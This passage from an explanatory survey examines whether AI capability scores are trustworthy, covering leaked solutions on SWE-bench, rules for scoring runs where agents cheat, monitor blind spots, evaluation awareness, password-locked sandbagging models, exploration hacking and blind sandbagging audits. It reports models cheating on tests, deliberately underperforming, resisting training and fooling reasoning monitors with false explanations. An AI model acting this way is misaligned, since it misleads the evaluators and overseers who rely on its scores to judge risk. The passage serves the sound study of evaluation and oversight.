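Opus 4.6 also lost less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro. Because the models' losses differ so much, leakage can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer led Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points with the usual access and trailed it by more than 4 with restricted access. Restricting access also cut Opus 4.8's apparent improvement over Opus 4.6 from 15 points to 6. Cursor promotes its own benchmark as an alternative, but its model had the largest drop in the study, so the company is less likely to have chosen its method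 to look good.

A separate comparison found a drop of similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test by the builders of SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version of the benchmark. When they blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of each. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the model's pass rate fell by about 23 percentage points.

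Jain also had an AI agent review the records of all 731 Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. The agent concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would cut the score from 87.1% to about 32%, far below the 73.0% it scored with restricted access. If restricting access did not change the model's results on the other tasks, it could solve about three quarters of the looked-up tasks on its own.

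The share of runs that reviewers flag is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, classed more than 12% of the Opus 4.6 runs it reviewed on SWE-bench Pro as cheating. In Jain's experiment, the same model lost less than 1 point. The set-ups differed, but both results could be right if Opus 4.6 mostly looked up solutions it could have written itself.

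The score with restricted access also depends on more than skill. The model may remember some solutions from training, and Jain describes part of the restriction as a best effort. Cutting off the web also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, which could lower the score. Some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost may come from the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI considers broken, since a model can pass an unfair task by copying the reference solution.

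Many evaluators now block access to solutions before testing. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI allows no network access and removes each project's later history. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also closed the known routes to solutions before it tested models on SWE-bench Pro. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scores 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. This fits Jain's finding that the model gained little from leaks, although CAIS and Anthropic used different scaffolds. CAIS warns that stronger models may find routes it hasn't closed.

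Blocking the network isn't always possible, because some tasks require downloads. Adams and colleagues also object that searching for information is part of what people want from an agent. They added an instruction not to use existing solutions, which reduced this but didn't end it. The instruction also makes it fairer to penalise a model that uses them, because the task states the rule.

Jain saw more attempts to find existing solutions when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. Evaluators who push a model to show its full capability may therefore get more invalid runs along with more real successes.

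### How to score an invalid run

Evaluators who find an invalid run can count it as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeding honestly in 45, failing honestly in 30 and cheating in 25. The table shows its score under each rule and the 50% time horizons that METR (2026) calculated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the same rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Score in the example | Correct if the agent could have honestly solved | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
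|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 45% | None of the 25 | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 60% | The same share of the 25 as of the rest | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 70% | All of the 25 | More than 270 hours |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It normally counts such runs as failures, which gives the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, that is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is about 24 times as long.

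Counting cheating as failure tends to underestimate capability. In Jain's experiment, this rule would have given Opus 4.8 less than half the score it got when its access was restricted. The rule also mixes what a model can do with what it usually does, because if two models are equally skilled, the one that cheats more gets the lower score. That may suit a customer who wants an agent that follows instructions, but it is risky in a safety test, where a low score could make a capable model look harmless.

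Excluding the runs in which the agent cheated makes the score too high if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs then come from tasks it finds easier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding these runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

Counting cheating as success credits the model with software skills it may not have used. Finding a fault in a test takes some skill, which may matter to someone asking what an agent could achieve by any means. But exploiting a fault in a task designed to take a person days doesn't show that a model can do days of work. The result of counting cheating as success is also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

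METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. So the time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion, and the other scores could have similar problems if nobody checked the runs behind them as carefully.

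If evaluators repair the fault and repeat the run, they don't have to guess what the agent could have done without exploiting it. Anthropic did this for its multi-agent BrowseComp scores. Repeating the run takes more time and compute, particularly on tasks that take agents hours, and the agent may find another fault the second time.

Public rankings tend to count cheating as failure. Terminal-Bench requires run records for all passing attempts on its leaderboard and gives zero to any in which the model exploited a loophole. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* applies the same rule. Under this methodology, an agent that obtains the solution loses its point even if it also did real work, but one that looks for a solution, finds nothing and then works out the answer keeps it.

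Artificial Analysis publishes the share of all attempts that passed but then lost their point for cheating. With a pass-or-fail test, readers can use that share to work out what the score would be if those attempts counted as successes or were left out. If an agent scores 60% and the published share is 5%, its score would be 65% with those attempts counted as successes and 60/95, or 63%, with them left out. The share doesn't include attempts in which agents cheated and still failed, so it doesn't measure how often agents tried to cheat. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing these shares between benchmarks because it uses different checks for each.

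### What reviewers can miss

Reviewers first have to agree on what counts as cheating. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that found published code for a problem similar to its task and drew on it without copying it. Programmers do this all the time, and the researchers didn't think they could simply dismiss it as cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating, compared detection methods with human review. Models used as judges were highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. The judges' success is less reassuring for ambiguous cases like the one at Poolside.

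Monitors mostly find the patterns their designers had in mind. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results even though its first detection software had already checked those runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, a Claude model reviewed every run with web access, and people read only the runs it flagged. An improved version later found three more invalid runs, which lowered the score of Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0%. People had no chance to catch those runs the first time because the first version hadn't flagged them, and nobody knows how many the improved version missed.

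Monitors also raise false alarms. If real cases are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong, as with the detectors for leaked training data. People can correct this by reading the flagged runs, but they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many invalid ones the monitor missed. Jain gives no error rate for the agent that produced the 63% figure, so the figure could be too high or too low.

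Some invalid runs leave no evidence in the record. A model that learned a solution in training can write it down without searching for anything, and its commands may look like those of a model that worked the solution out. Written reasoning might reveal this, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influenced its answer. Outside evaluators also often don't get access to unedited reasoning, though OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

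Training can also make the record less useful, because a model penalised whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the reasoning in this way. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct fairly easy to see, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that an ordinary test before release can't determine whether they have, since the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

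## Whether systems perform differently when they are tested

A run record can look like a genuine failure even if the model could have solved the task. Whether this is a problem depends on three things that people often confuse: whether a model can recognise a test, whether it then behaves differently, and whether its capability score changes. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently without its score changing.

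### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Needham and others made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to identify which came from tests.

The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the ratings affects the score, so a model can't raise it by giving every transcript a high rating. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

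*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After reading each transcript, the model answers up to five binary questions. These are either direct (whether the conversation was a test) or indirect (such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone). The model's rating is the share of its answers that point to a test.

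The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set lowered some models' results by up to 0.08. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini, so the choice of real transcripts can change the ranking.

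Part of these results may come from cues that have little to do with testing. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. Labeling every chat a test and every agent run real would give an AUROC of 0.60. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites Devbunova's finding that detectors trained to separate benchmarks from chats mostly tracked prompt format. A genuine signal did appear with a better-matched set of prompts.

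An AUROC near 0.9 is also less useful than it sounds to a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. It roughly corresponds to flagging 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, more than 99% of the flags are wrong. A model that underperformed whenever it flagged a conversation would do badly on a fifth of its ordinary work, and its developer would probably notice. But a model could limit its underperformance to conversations it was very confident were tests, and some tests are much easier to recognise than others.

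### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Evaluators often count the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such remarks were so common.

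These counts can be too low because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested in under 1% of runs, but this doesn't show that they are unaware of the test. Evaluators of commercial models may also see only a summary of the reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026) warns that the summary may omit any mention of testing.

Asking the model directly whether it is being tested has the opposite bias. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

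Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters, comparing what the models write with their internal activity. They first recorded this activity on pairs of prompts, where one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the difference in activity to build a probe, a simple formula that rates how test-like the activity is on any new prompt.

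At the best layer of each model, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test gave no sign of awareness of being tested. On individual questions, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the model's activity did at least as well as the probe.

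Counting remarks is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the internal signal. But the probe may partly detect something else, such as the difference in style between casual chats and test questions.

Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6 using a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. In a contrived scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the tool often found signs of test awareness in runs where the model had written nothing about a test. However, Anthropic examined 50 tokens from each run and counted the run if any one of them showed awareness. If the tool had a 2% chance of a false alarm on each token, independent of the others, this rule would flag 64% of runs with no awareness.

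### Changing the cue

Researchers can test whether awareness of evaluation affects behaviour by changing the cue and keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* studies how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a statement to every prompt that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models that received the statement. Models can therefore behave differently when they are told they are being tested. However, they were also told that the prompt was designed to test their behaviour, which may have worked as an instruction to be careful. A model's own unprompted suspicion could have a smaller effect.

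Researchers can also make the test more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a person rated from 0 to 1 how aware models seemed of being tested. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.53 on 16 ordinary transcripts and 0.20 on nine from the more realistic version. The samples are very small, and lower awareness doesn't by itself show that the model behaved differently.

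A third method leaves the prompt unchanged and weakens the internal signal. Anthropic obtained the signal much as Heidari and colleagues did, by subtracting a model's activity on ordinary prompts from its activity on prompts that mention a test. It then suppressed the signal while the model responded. Because any interference can change a model's behaviour, Anthropic also suppressed unrelated patterns of activity as a control. The table combines Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

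| Outcome | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in automated audits | Modest rise, with a weaker rise in the control | Moderate rise with one of four signals |
| Blackmail | Slight rise with some signals | Stayed near zero |
| Sabotage of research | No change | Stayed near zero |
| Deceiving or flattering users | Worse with some signals, better with others | Stayed near zero |
| Accuracy on biology questions | No significant change | No significant change |

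The first four rows are about how the models chose to behave, and the last is about capability. The clearest effect was on Opus 4.6 in the audits, where it cooperated more with harmful requests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than its test results imply. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, that considering whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

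Results also differ between models. Anthropic considers the effect noticeably weaker in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, although the two experiments weren't identical. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that changing the signal affected models differently.

The biology questions came from two parts of LAB-Bench, one on laboratory protocols and one on cloning genes. Anthropic also suppressed signals linked to refusal, in case the models were withholding knowledge that seemed dangerous, and accuracy still didn't change significantly. This is some evidence against underperformance on those questions, but the intervention was incomplete. In the blackmail scenario, it greatly reduced the signs of unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 but left them fairly common. If the same was true on LAB-Bench, the model could still have underperformed.

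Awareness can also raise a score, as in the BrowseComp run in which Opus 4.6 identified the test and obtained the answers.

### Models with a locked ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation methods on models whose true ability is known. Their password-locked models perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For programming tasks, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate one with 1 billion whenever the password was missing.

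An elicitation method, applied without the password, recovers this share of the hidden ability:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. An evaluator testing an ordinary model would see the rise from 10% to 50% but wouldn't know that another 10 points were missing.

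Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, this took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a page of code. Models that had to explain mistakes in code improved quickly but never reached the score they got with the password.

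The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that weaker model but often remained far below their own hidden level. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. This matters in practice because Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

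Training a model on one area of mathematics also unlocked its abilities in the others, and this often worked even when each area had its own password. Training on a subject in which the model had never learned to hide its ability was much less effective.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, only a way to recognise correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but did worse in mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced too few correct answers to learn from. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct, a round of 640 has a 6% chance of containing a correct one. When no answer is correct, the method trains on 64 wrong ones picked at random.

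A model could also exploit this weakness by avoiding good answers during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks but kept their performance on related tasks. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they have enough information about their training. This shows that the models can form such a plan, but not that they could carry it out unnoticed in a real training run.

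### Blind trials

Evaluators of a new model don't know whether it is hiding capabilities, as the researchers did in Greenblatt's experiments. The contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, was blind for this reason. Two of the five models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd behaviours, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, meant to raise false suspicions.

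The evaluating team had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It found the model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling them all normal.

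Reading transcripts did not expose the underperforming models, because they had learned to copy a real weaker model and their mistakes looked natural. Internal probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one of the two models. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team found it hard to tell which signals to trust.

Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so it was a poor way to identify the underperforming ones. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to identify them, because the score after training is more useful whether or not the model was underperforming. Training on tests where the models weren't underperforming didn't restore their performance, which fits what Greenblatt and colleagues found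 with subjects in which their models had never hidden their ability.

The trial is too small to give a reliable detection rate. One correct answer in five gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 62%, and a single team made all the judgements. The evaluators did better in an easier practice round, where they missed only one underperforming model.

Other detection methods also have limits. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes adding random noise to a model's parameters. The noise can disrupt the tendency to underperform more than the underlying skill, so a model that improves afterwards is suspected of underperforming before. The method needs access to the parameters, which few outside evaluators have. The same paper cites an experiment in which frontier models got past monitors of their written reasoning 16% to 36% of the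 time by inventing false explanations. Internal probes don't need the model to write anything, but according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), their results vary between models and they often fail on types of deception other than the one they were built for.

### Whether planted underperformance is realistic

Password-locked models are a fairly good stand-in for what a dishonest developer could produce, since such a developer could train a model to fail an auditor's tests in exactly this way. They may also resemble some cases where this happens by accident. For example, a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge with training that only hides it, and the model will then do badly on tests.

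Models with a planted habit of holding back are a weaker guide to a model that holds back for its own reasons, because a planted habit is a simple rule and may be easy to train away. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a very small model that learned the rule from the start of its training instead of at the end. Unlocking the hidden skill took two to four times as much data, though still not much. They also note that their models had recently been trained on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to bring back.

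In other ways, the planted models may be harder to catch. They underperform automatically, without needing to reason about it, so they leave no written evidence of a plan. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might write its plan down. However, it might also notice attempts to elicit its full ability and resist them, which a simple password rule can't do.

*Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model a reason to underperform. The researchers train it on invented documents that describe developers retraining any model that scores too well on tests of dangerous abilities. They then tell it that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to retraining. Wrong answers in this situation are evidence that a model might underperform if it believed such a threat, but they don't show that it has done so on any real test, where nobody announces the threshold.

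### What a low score means

The main evidence that deliberate underperformance has little effect on current capability scores is the lack of observed cases outside these experiments. Anthropic had another Claude model check 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for refusals or deliberate mistakes, and researchers who read the flagged transcripts found no explicit underperformance. To lower a true score of 80% to 70%, a model would have to deliberately fail one in eight of the tasks it could solve. If Opus 4.6 had done this, the 1,000 transcripts should include many such failures, and the grading model would have had to miss all of them.

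It could miss them if the model never wrote about its intentions, because the runs would then look like ordinary mistakes. Anthropic therefore also looked for tasks on which later versions of Opus 4.6 did clearly worse than earlier ones, as they would if the model had learned during training to hold back. It found eight among about 200. Refusals explained three, and Anthropic attributed three more to other causes, such as an exploitable test. It had no clear explanation for the remaining two, though it suspected harmless variation. This check can't detect a model that held back from the start, or one that improved enough to hide the effect.

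Anthropic concedes that both checks could miss subtle enough underperformance, but thinks a current model would be unlikely to underperform consistently without sometimes writing about it. That seems reasonable for the models it tested. On ordinary benchmarks, where a model has no obvious reason to fail on purpose, broken tasks and leaked answers are much better documented sources of error. Anthropic's argument will weaken if newer models keep getting better at recognising tests and write less about it.

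Evaluators have the strongest reason to treat scores as lower bounds when they test for dangerous abilities. A failure may reflect a poor prompt, a refusal or a hidden ability, and the blind trial suggests that evaluators can't reliably tell which. A score inflated by leaks or cheating isn't a lower bound, so evaluators have to rule those out first. They can then reduce the remaining uncertainty by training the model on a few correct answers before they test it, but someone has to be able to write those answers. Once a model may exceed the best human experts, evaluators have to use reinforcement learning instead. That method was less reliable with Greenblatt's locked models, and the models in *Exploration Hacking* had learned to resist it.
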